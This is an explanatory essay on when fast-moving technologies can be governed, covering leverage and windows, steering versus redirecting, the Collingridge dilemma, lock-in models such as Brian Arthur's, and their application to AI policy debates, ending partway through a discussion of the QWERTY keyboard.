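# When a Fast-Moving Technology Can Still Be Governed, and Whether to Steer or Redirect It

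## What are leverage, windows, steering and redirecting?

Technology governance consists of the laws, standards, subsidies, contracts and informal pressure that governments, firms and citizens use to try to influence what engineers build and how people use it. How well it works depends heavily on timing. A new technology is usually easy to change, but few people yet know what it will do. By the time it is familiar, factories, habits, laws and whole neighbourhoods have grown up around it and made it hard to change. Economists, political scientists, philosophers and historians have each studied parts of this problem, mostly using different terms, and the rapid development of artificial intelligence (AI) has made it more urgent.

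A technology's *trajectory* is what people build, in what order, how fast and for what uses. Innovation economists use the word more narrowly. *Technological paradigms, patterns of learning and development* (Cimoli and Dosi, 1995) defines it as the gradual improvement of a basic design within one body of engineering knowledge. For an aeroplane, that would mean changes in wing load, take-off weight, speed and range. The broader sense also includes who flies and where, which is often what a government most wants to influence.

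### A city before and after its suburbs

Los Angeles's streetcars are an everyday example. They dominated transit in the county from the 1890s to the early 1910s and were gone by 1963, according to *Vestiges of Transit* (Brooks and Lutz, 2019). Brooks and Lutz measured the distance from each of the county's 2.3 million properties to the nearest vanished streetcar, as they explain in *Long Dead Streetcars Still Shape L.A. Neighborhoods*, published by Zócalo Public Square. Land within half a kilometre is still more than twice as densely populated as land two kilometres away. The density gap between places very close to the old routes and those farther away stayed at about 3,000 people per square kilometre from 1940 to 2010, even as the whole county filled up.

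Other features of these places, such as nearness to a major road, account for only about a third of the pattern. Zoning accounts statistically for nearly all of it, although Brooks and Lutz cannot tell whether the zoning rules cause the density or merely follow the politics and economics that do. According to the UCLA Lewis Center (2019), an urban research centre, the modern rail system influences density less than the defunct stops do, partly because zoning is stricter now than in earlier transit eras.

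By comparison, a city that has not yet spread can secure land for its roads cheaply. Lamson-Hall's *Planning for Rapid Urban Expansion* advises fast-growing cities to work out how much ground they will cover in thirty years and buy the land for the main roads now. These strips should be at least 30 metres wide and about a kilometre apart, which takes up some 5% of the expansion area. Cities that wait until the builders arrive pay far more. In Valledupar, Colombia, the plan costs almost nothing because ranchers and farmers are happy to donate land, according to the Marron Institute's *Sprawl Can Be Beautiful*. Most nineteenth-century American cities also reserved their street grids in advance, by compulsory purchase. Works in Progress' *Why the developing world needs wider streets* notes that this displaced far fewer people than cutting roads through built-up districts.

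*Leverage* is how much a given effort improves the trajectory, compared with the same effort at another time. A *window* is a period in which leverage is much higher than before or after it. Effort can come too early as well as too late. A planner who marked out road corridors two centuries ahead would be guessing where the city will grow, so the window for buying road land presumably opens later than that.

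Once the window has closed, the city may be in one of several conditions that people often confuse. *Path dependence* means that an outcome depends on earlier events as well as present conditions, as density in Los Angeles does. *Lock-in* is stronger and means that leaving the current path is so difficult or expensive that hardly anyone does. Street layouts come close to this. *A high-resolution global time series of street-network sprawl* (Barrington-Leigh and Millard-Ball, 2025) reports that cities rarely change them even after fires, wartime bombing and earthquakes. *Global trends toward urban street-network sprawl*, an earlier paper by the same researchers (2020), warned that today's layouts may lock in patterns of energy use and emissions for a century or more. Neither term implies that the path is bad. In *Path dependence* (2007), the economic historian Paul David, who did much to make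 the idea standard, distinguishes path dependence from lock-in to an inefficient outcome.

A *point of no return* is the moment after which people can no longer prevent an outcome by any means available to them. Human extinction is the clear case. Street layouts have not passed such a point, since governments have built new roads through crowded districts when they wanted them badly enough. The political scientist Paul Pierson writes in *Increasing returns, path dependence, and the study of politics* (2000) that some courses of action become "almost impossible to reverse", which means that reversing them is still possible. Calling a state irreversible when it is only very hard to reverse overstates the case for acting quickly.

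*Lag* is the time between a change in the technology and the moment a response takes effect. Los Angeles, for example, adopted its first zoning code in 1922, around a decade after the streetcars' best years, and the code largely confirmed what builders had already done. A *focusing event* is a sudden, visible harm or shock that puts an issue on the political agenda. An earthquake is surely one, and it also destroys buildings, yet street patterns have survived earthquakes, which is a reason to doubt that a shock alone will undo lock-in.

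*Option value* is the value of keeping a choice open until people know more. City Journal's *The Genius of Dirt Roads* points out that main roads 60 to 100 feet wide have room for bus lanes and bicycle paths as well as ordinary traffic. A city can therefore reserve the strips now and decide between cars and public transport later. The philosopher William MacAskill's *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020) includes a small calculation that shows how to put a number on this value. Suppose the city has a 60% chance of choosing the right use today and would have an 80% chance with better evidence, and that the right choice is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. The evidence is then worth 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, so the city should be willing to sacrifice up to that much to keep the choice open until the evidence arrives.

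### Speed, order and destination

A city building rail lines can choose how fast to build, whether to build before or after the houses go up, and whether to serve dense corridors or detached houses with garages. Speed, order and destination can each be influenced separately, although public argument tends to narrow to speed. Andy Stirling (2024), in *Responsibility and the hidden politics of directionality*, blames the habit of picturing innovation as a race along a single track. Within that picture, people can ask how much, how fast and at what risk, but have trouble asking which way, who says so and why. Stirling prefers to treat innovation as a vector, which has a direction as well as a size.

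Holden Karnofsky draws a similar distinction in *Rowing, Steering, Anchoring, Equity, Mutiny*, an essay on the blog Cold Takes that compares the world to a ship. Rowers try to reach the current destination sooner through science, technology and economic growth, while those who steer look for a better destination. The essay also discusses differential technological development, the idea of changing the order in which technologies arrive. Its supporters want to speed up some technologies and delay others, at least until people can make the dangerous ones safer. This need not change the overall pace of research.

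These objects can be hard to separate in practice. Where outcomes are path-dependent, changing the order can also change the destination. For example, a streetcar line that reaches open land early may produce a dense neighbourhood that lasts a century, while a rail line that arrives after the land is zoned may have much less effect. And if a technology speeds up while the lag in responding to it stays the same, more of its path becomes fixed before any response arrives.

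### Three kinds of influence, and a word with many meanings

*Steering* means making repeated, correctable adjustments to a trajectory, guided by what people learn along the way. For example, a transport department might count passengers every year and change its bus routes accordingly. *Learning to steer* means building the foresight, institutions and coordination that later adjustments will need, as the department does when it first sets up the count and trains staff to interpret it. *Redirecting* means trying to replace a trajectory or stop it, as a council does when it rips out its tram lines to make room for cars. In Cimoli and Dosi's vocabulary, an equally drastic move in engineering would usually mean a change of paradigm, the shared body of knowledge behind a design.

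Writers on technology use these words inconsistently, especially "steering". Many use it for any deliberate influence on where a technology goes. Karnofsky's use of it includes choosing a wholly new destination. *Steering Technological Progress*, an economics paper, uses it for guiding innovation towards better-paid jobs, and robot taxes are among the paper's applications. Stirling places steering between "directing", which drives innovation towards an end already given, and "directionality", which keeps many possible ends in view. He includes efforts to discontinue established technologies, which is redirecting by any strict reading. The OECD's *Steering AI's future* is about governance that anticipates developments and adapts to them, so its subject is mostly learning to steer. Strange Cities' *The Choice Transition* uses "deliberate steering" on the largest scale, for a possible future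 in which far-sighted choice governs which forces shape history. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has contrasted steering with stopping, saying that people can steer the bus but can't stop it.

Using "steering" loosely to include redirecting is a problem, because the main sceptical argument doesn't apply equally to both. The Economic Innovation Group, an American think tank, argues in *AI: To Steer or Not To Steer* that nobody can know in advance where innovation leads. The microwave oven began when a man noticed his candy bar melting beside a magnetron, and the gene-editing tool CRISPR came from curiosity about repeated DNA sequences in bacteria. This is a strong objection to redirecting, which requires somebody to judge the destination beforehand. Steering in the strict sense requires less foresight, because the people doing it expect to be wrong and plan to adjust.

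People steering a technology may be unable to undo a wrong turn. TU Wien's *Are We Losing Control?* argues that every turn changes the terrain ahead in unexpected ways. A regulator who repeals a rule has to deal with firms and users who have already adapted to it, whereas a driver on a fixed road can correct an error by turning the wheel the other way.

### Placing familiar measures

Steering and redirecting are best seen as two ends of a spectrum. To place a measure on it, one can ask what happens to the technology's current path if the measure succeeds, and how easily the people in charge can revise the measure as they learn more. The table applies both questions to measures common in debates about new technologies. Disclosure rules require developers to report what they are building or what has gone wrong. Staged release means giving a product to a few users first and to more as results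 come in. A moratorium is a temporary halt.

| Measure | Acts mainly on | Usual place on the line | What would move it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure rules | What people know; the path only indirectly | Learning to steer | Heavy penalties tied to the disclosures, which would make the rules a brake |
| Staged release | Speed and order | Steering | Stages that go ahead whatever the results, which would make it only a timetable |
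| Subsidy for an alternative | Order, and in time destination | Middle | Size and duration |
| Moratorium | Speed | Undecided until one knows what ends it | A condition for resuming, or the lack of one |
| Ban | Destination | Redirecting | A narrow scope within a technology that otherwise continues |

A subsidy is hard to classify because the same payment can serve different plans. A city that runs one tram line at a loss to preserve the skills and the right of way, in case it wants trams again, is buying option value. If it pays for trams until driving declines, it is redirecting. Often the people who vote for the money disagree about which they are doing.

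Whether a ban counts as steering or redirecting depends on which trajectory one means. Closing a single shopping street to cars completely ends the use of that street by cars, but changes the city's transport only slightly and reversibly. Much of the disagreement over "extreme" and "moderate" measures arises because people have different trajectories in mind. A ban also does not determine what replaces the banned technology. Stirling warns that campaigns to end a technology can leave the choice of replacement to whoever is already powerful, and gives as an example the attention that nuclear power and carbon capture receive when climate policy concentrates on discontinuing fossil fuels.

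A pause can be a form of either steering or redirecting. Karnofsky is generally unenthusiastic about "anchoring", his word for holding the ship in place, but he accepts one version of it, which is making change gradual so that people can correct course as they go. A pause of that kind is steering, because it gives slow institutions time to catch up and ends when an inspection is complete or a safeguard works. Other people may back the same pause in the hope that investors and engineers will leave for good, which makes it redirecting. The terms for resuming are the best evidence of which it is, since a pause with terms that nobody could ever meet is a ban.

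A policy's effect can differ from its stated aim, even when that aim is honest. Puffert's *Path Dependence* summarises the economist Brian Arthur's model of competing techniques, in which a technique that gains a large enough early lead becomes the better choice for everyone, including those who at first preferred its rival. So a halt meant to be temporary could give a competing technique a permanent lead, unintentionally redirecting the field.

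### Leverage is not importance

A period can matter enormously even if nobody living in it can affect the outcome. MacAskill asks whether the present is the most influential time in history, and he defines a time's influence as the expected good a person can do by directly spending a unit of resources then. He imagines a hunter-gatherer who had the chance to shape the whole future of humanity but no means of knowing it. That person lived at what he calls a pivotal time, but not an influential one, because without the knowledge there was nothing useful to do. Similarly, a high risk of extinction that nobody could reduce would be of historical interest but would not help anyone decide what to do.

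The reverse also happens. Road corridors in Valledupar will not decide the fate of the species, but a modest effort there at the right moment achieves a great deal.

Leverage is close to MacAskill's concept, but it concerns the path of one technology and compares times instead of measuring the good done at each. Two of his refinements also apply to leverage. First, he prefers to speak of a person at a time rather than a time alone, because a farmer in the Central African Republic may lack opportunities that others have in the same year. Similarly, a window may be open to a minister or a company board but closed to almost everyone else. Second, he counts only direct spending, not investment. Learning to steer is much like investment, because most of its benefit comes through what later people manage to do. A poor moment for steering could therefore be an excellent one for learning how. Andreas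 Mogensen (2022), in *The Hinge of History Hypothesis*, objects that MacAskill's definition leaves important ambiguities unresolved, and he rejects both of the arguments MacAskill builds on it against the idea that the present is unusually important.

Ignorance held the hunter-gatherer back. People know least about a technology in its early years, when it is also easiest to change. The British scholar David Collingridge called this a dilemma in 1980.

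## Why is a technology easiest to change when least is known about it?

Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* that people can avoid a technology's harms only if they know the harms are coming and can still change the technology. He thought these two conditions rarely hold at the same time. Early on, people can change the technology but know too little about its dangers to justify doing so, and "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". Genus and Stirling quote that passage in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018) and complain that writers on innovation cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with the rest of his argument.

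Part of the difficulty is that a new technology is still changing, and many of its effects don't exist yet. Edward Parson, a professor of environmental law, explains in *Social Control of Technological Risks* that the effects become visible only after firms have widely sold products based on the technology and people have changed their behaviour in response. Engineers could have measured the exhaust of a single early car, but not the traffic and suburbs that followed once many people drove.

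Even inventors often cannot foresee how their technology will develop. David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’*, notes that the Remington engineers who finished the first commercially successful QWERTY typewriters never imagined touch-typing manuals. The companies behind the Betamax and VHS video formats did not foresee how much pre-recorded films and rental shops would matter. David insists that these people acted rationally and deliberately, mostly for profit, but could not foresee the complementary inventions that others would later add. More laboratory work on the typewriter would presumably not have revealed them.

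The other part of the problem is power. Collingridge wrote that by the time a technology's bad effects come to light, it is often "so much part of the whole economics and social fabric" that controlling it is extremely difficult (quoted in Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism*, 2018). By then many people have invested in it, work in it or are used to it. Genus and Stirling add two obstacles from his book that later writers tend to overlook. One is competition, which can lead firms or whole countries to race to perfect the same design and stop looking at alternatives. The other is the dogmatism of experts whose work serves the large organisations that commission it. In the 1930s, for example, the findings of Kehoe, the leading scientific authority on lead in the environment, came to determine an incorrect threshold for safe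 exposure. Power and information are therefore less separate than the simple statement of the dilemma suggests, since the people with most to lose from a discovery can influence whether anyone makes it.

Collingridge drew first on nuclear power, the main sources of air and water pollution, and the history of the car. In that book and a later one he also examined system-built tower blocks, large irrigation schemes in developing countries and the American space shuttle. The large projects among these took years to plan, came in big units, needed a lot of capital and depended on specialised infrastructure. Such features can make each unit of output cheap if everything goes to plan, but they make mistakes slow and expensive to correct. A sample weighted towards large projects shows how bad the dilemma can get, but it is much weaker evidence of how often the dilemma arises with smaller technologies,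 such as kitchen appliances.

### Making mistakes cheap

Collingridge still thought control was possible. He started from the philosopher Karl Popper's view that people will always make errors, and from the political scientist Charles Lindblom's case for proceeding by small steps. He argued that if nobody can predict a technology's effects, governments and firms should stop demanding predictions and choose technologies that can be corrected cheaply when the choice turns out to be wrong. He called such choices *corrigible*.

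He defined the *control cost* of a decision as the cost of applying the remedy once somebody has found the mistake. He called a decision *insensitive to error* if people can find and fix a mistake quickly and the wrong choice costs little more than the right one would have. When nobody can estimate the control cost in advance, he advised picking the option with the lowest fixed costs, because less money is lost if the choice proves mistaken.

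Suppose an electricity company can build one large plant for 100 million dollars, or ten small ones, one a year, for 12 million each. If demand grows as forecast, the large plant saves 20 million. If demand stalls after two years, a company building small plants can stop after spending 24 million, while a company that built the large plant has spent 100 million on capacity it mostly doesn't need. The small plants cost less on average if the chance of a stall exceeds about 21%. The large plant provides economies of scale, but the company that builds it gives up the ability to change its plans as it learns more about demand.

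Energy planners may never notice this drawback, because of what Collingridge called the *hedging circle*. They fear shortages, so they forecast demand generously and build large power stations to meet it. Customers respond to the plentiful supply by using more electricity. Demand then rises roughly as forecast, which the planners take as proof that they were right to build. Efficiency measures and small local plants look risky throughout, although nobody has given them a fair trial.

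Collingridge therefore gave governments modest advice. They should keep several technical options open, avoid decisions that they can't take in small steps, and keep scrutinising a technology long after it is established. This approach keeps steering possible by choosing technologies that can be steered. Genus and Stirling infer that he would have opposed lavish subsidies for a favoured technology and industrial policies that try to pick winners.

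Collingridge's approach does not address problems for which small steps are too slow. Genus and Stirling concede that problems such as climate change seem to call for urgent, broad transformation. They suggest that many small changes can add up to a radical one, but admit that the tension remains. Collingridge also wanted the people affected by a technology to have a say in it, but did not explain how to identify them or how to give them influence over powerful opponents.

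### Narrow windows and blind giants

Paul David reached a similar position by studying technical standards. His 1987 chapter *Some new standards for the economics of standardization in the information age* concerns technologies, such as telephones and computer systems, that become more attractive to each new user as others adopt them. David uses the term *narrow windows* for the short, unpredictable periods in which a modest public intervention can still change the outcome. He calls public agencies *blind giants* because they have the most power over a network technology just when they know least about which version to favour.

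David's argument closely resembles Collingridge's, but his concern is broader than harm, since a country can commit itself to a mediocre standard that injures nobody. A government can also do damage through the size of its purchases. If an army or a health service places a huge early order for one system, it may decide which rival wins before anybody has compared them properly.

In his 2000 paper, David suggests that public policy could try to keep the market from committing itself irrevocably before people know enough about what an early decision will imply. Critics of his work on path dependence assumed that he wanted governments to choose the winning technology, a conclusion he calls glib. He thinks the best role for government may be to improve the information on which firms and agencies base their choices. He also argues that economists should ask which public action suits each stage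 of a market's development and track how fast the relevant knowledge is growing, since that determines when further delay stops being worthwhile.

Collingridge would make a commitment easier to undo, while David would postpone it. Postponement requires less knowledge than picking a winner, so it suits a government that has power but little information. Officials still have to recognise that a choice is about to become permanent and guess whether useful information is likely to arrive soon. They also need the power to hold off people who want to proceed.

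### A model of leverage

A small model shows how learning and entrenchment interact. It is purely illustrative, with invented rates. Suppose that after t years a share e^(-at) of a technology is still open to change, where a is the yearly rate of entrenchment. Suppose also that people have by then learned a share 1 − e^(-bt) of what they need to know to improve it, where b is the yearly rate of learning. Leverage is the two shares multiplied together:

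L(t) = e^(-at)(1 − e^(-bt))

On this scale, 1 is what the same effort would achieve if people had complete knowledge on the first day. Leverage begins at zero, because nobody yet knows what to do, and eventually sinks back towards zero because nobody can do it. Setting the derivative to zero gives e^(bt) = 1 + b/a, so the peak comes at

t* = (1/b) ln(1 + b/a)

If a = 0.1 and b = 0.3, the peak comes after 4.6 years, when 63% of the technology is still open to change and people know 75% of what they need. The product of these two shares is 0.47.

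If a decision takes three years to have any effect, people make it with today's knowledge, but it acts on a technology that has had three more years to become harder to change. This lag multiplies leverage at every moment by e^(-3a).

| Case | a | b | Best time to decide (years) | Peak leverage, no lag | Peak leverage, three-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.1 | 0.3 | 4.6 | 0.47 | 0.35 |
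| Both rates triple | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 0.47 | 0.19 |
| Only entrenchment triples | 0.3 | 0.3 | 2.3 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Only learning triples | 0.1 | 0.9 | 2.6 | 0.70 | 0.52 |

The height of the peak depends only on the ratio of b to a, so tripling both rates leaves it unchanged but makes everything happen three times as fast. If a window is the period in which leverage is at least half its maximum, it shrinks from about 13 years in the starting case to a little over four. People who could also decide and act three times as fast would lose nothing.

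Speed does lower the peak if some part of the process stays slow. When entrenchment speeds up and learning doesn't, the peak falls from 0.47 to 0.25. When both speed up but institutions still need three years, it falls from 0.35 to 0.19, and only cutting the lag to one year restores it to 0.35. A complaint that a technology is "moving too fast" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies what the technology is outrunning. Learning faster is the useful response if the technology is outrunning research, but quicker procedures will help more than additional research if it is outrunning parliaments or courts.

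The model simplifies by treating learning and entrenchment as separate. People learn about a technology largely by using it, and use also entrenches it, so a regulator who keeps a product off the market altogether slows both. Staged release is appealing partly because people may learn a lot from the first users' experience while the technology becomes only slightly entrenched.

The formula also omits the harm a badly informed rule can do. It gives zero leverage when knowledge is zero, but leverage in the first months might be negative. Its rates are constant, so it can't account for a discovery such as that a substance everyone thought safe is destroying the ozone layer. And it includes only a single effort, while Collingridge's remedy consists of many small efforts, each informed by the last.

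### The evidence dilemma in AI

*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) applies Collingridge's argument to AI and pairs it with the *pacing problem*, legal scholars' term for the structural inability of legal institutions to keep up with technological change. The pacing problem is the lag in the model. The paper also cites research that found many of the risks of generative AI, which produces text and images, became apparent only after companies had deployed it widely.

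The *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific review by experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls a related problem the *evidence dilemma*. AI systems gain abilities quickly, while good evidence about their risks accumulates slowly. According to the 2026 edition, policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm.

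The first of those dangers is a useful addition to Collingridge's argument, because rules, like technologies, can become hard to change. For example, Chesterman (2026) notes in *Architecture Without an Architect* that the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1984, read literally, threatened people with jail for sharing a password with a spouse. Most of the legislators who wrote it probably had little idea how people would come to use computers.

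Both sides of the argument about AI regulation can find support in the dilemma, depending on which half they emphasise. Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025), in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, quote the American government's 2025 AI Action Plan, which warns against "smothering" AI in bureaucracy "at this early stage", when little is known about it. Eguiluz and colleagues worry more that regulators will be powerless later, and they present the European Union's AI Act as a way out of the dilemma. They particularly like its *regulatory sandboxes*, in which developers train and test systems under official supervision before selling them, and the authorities can halt an experiment that goes wrong. Such a sandbox should help people learn about a technology faster, before it becomes too entrenched. However, their evidence that regulation helps innovation comes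 largely from medicines and aviation, where the harms are physical and easier to count.

A narrower dispute is about how much proof a government should demand before it regulates. People who call for "evidence-based AI policy" often want a high standard. Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that too high a standard leads governments to neglect whole classes of risk, and that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used similar language to delay regulation. They want the first AI rules to focus on finding out what the risks are. Rishi Bommasani and colleagues are more sympathetic to such calls in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (2025), but they also want governments to help produce the evidence, for instance by encouraging tests before release and protecting outside researchers who probe AI systems for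 faults.

The two camps thus agree about a fair amount of what to do first, but they still disagree about how much is lost by waiting. Suppose, in the model, that a government refuses to act until it has 90% of the knowledge it needs. With the starting rates this takes 7.7 years, and leverage, ignoring lag, is then 0.42, close to the best possible 0.47. If entrenchment is three times as fast and learning is no faster, the wait is just as long but leverage falls to 0.09, when acting at the right moment would have given 0.25. A strict standard of evidence therefore sacrifices little leverage if learning is much faster than entrenchment, but can sacrifice most of it otherwise. People who disagree about AI regulation may be disagreeing about the ratio of those two speeds, which nobody has measured.

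### How far the dilemma holds

Critics have found exceptions to each part of Collingridge's dilemma, including the part about what people can know at the start. Early ignorance doesn't easily explain the adoption of leaded petrol, for example. When General Motors proposed adding lead to petrol about a century ago, alarmed scientists urged the government to investigate, according to BBC News' *Why did we use leaded petrol for so long?*. Workers at plants that made the additive had died, and others had hallucinated insects. The European Environment Agency's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* recounts that the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson told a conference that lead was as serious a menace to public health as infectious disease. He predicted that conditions would worsen gradually as the poisoning spread. The United States chose leaded petrol in 1925 anyway. In Britain, the push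 for unleaded fuel only gathered momentum with a campaign that began in 1981.

Parson argues that such foresight is possible because new technologies still consume known materials and give off known pollutants. Even disruptive innovation, he writes, "does not disrupt the periodic table of the elements". Sometimes only a few people have the relevant knowledge. Demos Helsinki's *What is the Collingridge dilemma* acknowledges that those closely involved in developing a technology may know its early consequences. An outside regulator could then learn a great deal by requiring them to disclose what they know.

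A defender of Collingridge can reply that Henderson's warning stands out because he was right. Experts also warned in the 1970s that experiments in recombinant DNA, which splices genetic material from different organisms, might release something catastrophic, and others later feared that particle colliders might destroy the Earth. The research went ahead after reviews, and neither disaster happened, although Parson allows that humanity may just have been lucky. At the time, officials could not easily have told the good warnings from the bad. Chemistry also doesn't help when nobody knows how a substance causes harm. Smog from car exhausts, the build-up of pesticides in animals and the destruction of ozone by refrigerant gases all came as surprises. Parson expects the novelty of a mechanism of harm to predict trouble better than the novelty of a technology.

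Early knowledge changes the best time to act. If people in the starting case begin with half of what they need to know, leverage peaks after 2.3 years instead of 4.6, and reaches 0.60. If they begin with three-quarters or more, the best time to act is the first day.

Others object to the word "control" because it suggests that someone is in charge. Chesterman makes a similar complaint about a recent book on AI governance that uses the word "we" more than 400 times. States have power over markets, infrastructure and companies, he writes, while a small number of private firms decide what to build, how quickly and with which safeguards. These actors may have little reason to use their different powers for a common purpose. A handful of engineers might therefore find a technology easy to change when nobody else can change it.

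Collingridge understood this better than his vocabulary suggests. Genus and Stirling quote him describing how learning by trial and error requires co-ordination between interest groups that share power and can each veto a decision. But vetoes take time to negotiate, so the arrangement he favoured for catching mistakes would also lengthen the lag. How widely control is spread also varies a good deal. Governments can restrain risky laboratory research through the grants that pay for it, as the United States did when it suspended funding for experiments that make dangerous viruses more transmissible. They can't use grants to restrain thousands of hobbyists with gene-editing kits, which Parson reports were on sale for about $200. Once a capability has spread that far, Parson sees little choice except to intervene earlier in research or hope for the best.

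The claim that control weakens as a technology ages has held up worst of the three. Parson reviews about forty years of experience since Collingridge's formative cases and finds that rich democracies have brought many risks under control at a late stage. Civil aviation became extraordinarily safe. He even counts nuclear power, which Collingridge considered the clearest example of the dilemma, as a safety success. The 1986 Chernobyl accident killed about 35 people soon afterwards and will cause an estimated 4,000 early deaths from cancer. By comparison, pollution from coal-fired power stations was killing an estimated 13,200 Americans a year in 2010. Engineers built several layers of protection into reactors, a few competent organisations ran them, and almost nobody opposed strict safety rules.

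This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks late control is impossible, but it only partly answers Collingridge. He also objected that nuclear reactors are large, slow to build and expensive to abandon, and a good safety record doesn't change that. Parson himself lists the disposal of high-level waste and the diversion of material to weapons as serious unresolved risks. He adds that catching up late counts as success only if nature doesn't collapse in the meantime.

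The objection fits the model if part of a technology stays open to change indefinitely. If half of it does, and the rates are otherwise those of the starting case, leverage peaks at 0.66 after about eight years and settles at 0.5, so waiting past the peak loses relatively little leverage. It also matters which half stays open. Governments could make manufacturers clean up exhaust even after millions of dirty cars were on the road, because new cars with cleaner engines could use the same roads to reach the same suburbs.

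## How does a technology become hard to change?

A technology becomes hard to change largely because of what people have built, learnt and organised around it. A car seldom lasts more than twenty years, but the roads, garages and suburbs that suit cars have outlasted many generations of them. Economists explain much of this by *increasing returns*, which means that each new user makes a technology more attractive to the next. Pierson describes how each step along a chosen path makes it harder to switch to an alternative that once looked equally plausible.

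### What builds up around a technology

Engineers improve a design largely by using it and fixing what goes wrong, so *learning by doing* favours whichever design people already use. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) applies this to early cars. Steam, electric and petrol cars competed in the 1890s, and Arthur traces petrol's decisive edge in North America to 1896 to 1898, when one or two petrol designs were temporarily better than steam cars. Large manufacturers such as Ransom Olds switched to petrol, and steam never caught up. A 1970 NASA study concluded that a steam engine for cars could weigh about the same as a conventional one and cost no more in fuel, although Arthur warns readers to be cautious about such engineering claims.

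A *network effect* is the benefit people get from making the same choice as others. Arthur imagines an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers may use either side of the road. Drivers have no preference for either side at first, but soon care a great deal about using the same side as everyone else. Expectations can start this process early. Pierson notes that people who fear backing a loser try to guess which option will win, which helps the option they expect to win.

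*Sunk capital* is money already spent on buildings and equipment. The owner of an old machine compares its running costs with the full price of a new one, so inferior equipment can stay in service for years. Puffert considers this the least interesting source of path dependence because it ends when the equipment wears out. The effect lasts much longer if the parts have to fit one another. No railway equipment from the early nineteenth century is still in use, yet over half the world's railway routes have rails 4 feet 8½ inches apart, a width George Stephenson knew from coal tramways near Newcastle. Engineers have usually preferred a broader width, but track and wheels wear out at different times, and each replacement has to fit whatever remains.

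*Complementary skills and standards* have a similar effect, because a typist's training fits one keyboard and a programmer's code fits one language. Arthur lists FORTRAN, a programming language from the 1950s, among the technologies that people adopted for sound reasons and then found hard to leave when conditions changed.

*Organised interests* form among the people who earn their living from a technology. Pierson points out that a group with some political authority can use it to rewrite the rules in its own favour, so a small early advantage may grow into a large one. Such groups can also last a long time. He cites a study by the political scientist Theda Skocpol of American voluntary associations that had at some time enrolled more than 1% of the population, or 0.5% for single-sex groups. Of the forty founded before 1900, ten were still above the threshold a century or more after their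 founding.

*Habits of use* can keep a person from switching technologies even when they have no network, factory or lobby to worry about. *Analysis of Alternative Keyboards Using Learning Curves* had sixteen people repeatedly type the same passage on four alternative keyboards. Such keyboards may be easier on the body, but the loss of productivity while people learn them may keep them from spreading. Companies understand the value of early habits. Pierson quotes a marketing executive at America's National Football League who wanted to put a football in children's hands by the age of six, before anyone gave them a basketball.

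### Arthur's model of lock-in

Arthur's 1983 paper also contains the model he later published in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). Two technologies, A and B, compete to replace an obsolete one. People arrive one at a time in random order, choose whichever is better for them at that moment, and keep it. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B.

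Suppose that A is worth a to someone who prefers B, that B is worth b, and that each technology gains s in value with every adoption. If n_A people have already chosen A and n_B have chosen B, the two are now worth

a + s·n_A and b + s·n_B

This person therefore chooses A once

n_A − n_B > (b − a)/s

With b − a = 10 and s = 0.5, that happens when A's lead exceeds 20. From then on, even people who naturally prefer B choose A, and each choice lengthens A's lead, so nobody chooses B again. If A's supporters prefer it just as strongly, B would win in the same way once its lead exceeded 20. Because people arrive in random order, it takes about 440 adopters on average for either technology to gain such a lead. One of them is certain to do so eventually, but even someone who knew everyone's preferences couldn't predict which.

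A government that wants to rescue B can subsidise it. The table gives the subsidy that would make each kind of user indifferent between A and B, so anything slightly higher would lead them to choose B. The last column assumes that both kinds arrive equally often and that the government pays each arriving user to choose B until A's lead is back to 20.

| A's lead | Subsidy for a user who prefers B | Subsidy for a user who prefers A | Total cost of cutting the lead to 20 |
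|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | None | 15 | None |
| 30 | 5 | 25 | 128 |
| 100 | 40 | 60 | 2,420 |

Undoing a lead of 100 costs nineteen times as much as undoing a lead of 30, because the government has to pay more people and pay each of them more. A subsidy works far better if it starts early. Giving 5 to every buyer of B from the first day raises B's chance of winning from 50% to about 74%, but if the same subsidy starts when A leads by 30, B's chance is about 2%.

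Arthur therefore advises a government that clearly favours one technology to support it at the outset. He is wary of helping a lagging technology later, because a small subsidy achieves nothing and a large one may drive out the leader. He also admits that a technology's eventual merits can be hard to judge in advance, which is the half of Collingridge's dilemma that subsidies cannot solve.

In this model, lock-in depends on returns that keep increasing. If further use stops bringing improvements, the two technologies can keep sharing the market. Some technologies get worse as they spread. Hydroelectric power, for example, becomes more expensive once engineers have used the best dam sites.

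The model also assumes that nobody owns either technology. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, the best-known critics of the theory, think this assumption overlooks a remedy. Puffert explains their argument with another of Arthur's examples, in which everyone has the same tastes. A is worth 10 to its first user and gains 0.1 with each adoption, while B starts at 4 and gains 0.3. Each newcomer chooses A, although after ninety adoptions B would have been worth 31 and A only 19. A company that owned B could sell it below cost to early customers and recover the money later. If it started at once, it would have to compensate the first twenty users, at a total cost of 63. If it waited until A had ninety users, the total would be about 383. But the company has to foresee that B will be better, and the economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out that Arthur's approach applies to cases in which people have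 only limited information about the future.

### Did the wrong keyboard win?

The QWERTY keyboard is the most disputed example of lock-in. Christopher Sholes arranged the keys in 1873 so that his machine's type bars would jam less often. Paul David argues that the layout succeeded because typing schools and manuals first taught eight-finger touch typing on QWERTY machines. Offices bought the machines that trained typists could use, which gave new typists a reason to learn QWERTY too.

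August Dvorak patented a rival keyboard layout in 1932. David cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which faster typing on Dvorak's keyboard repaid the cost of retraining within ten days of full-time work. If that was right, employers were missing an easy profit by not retraining their typists.

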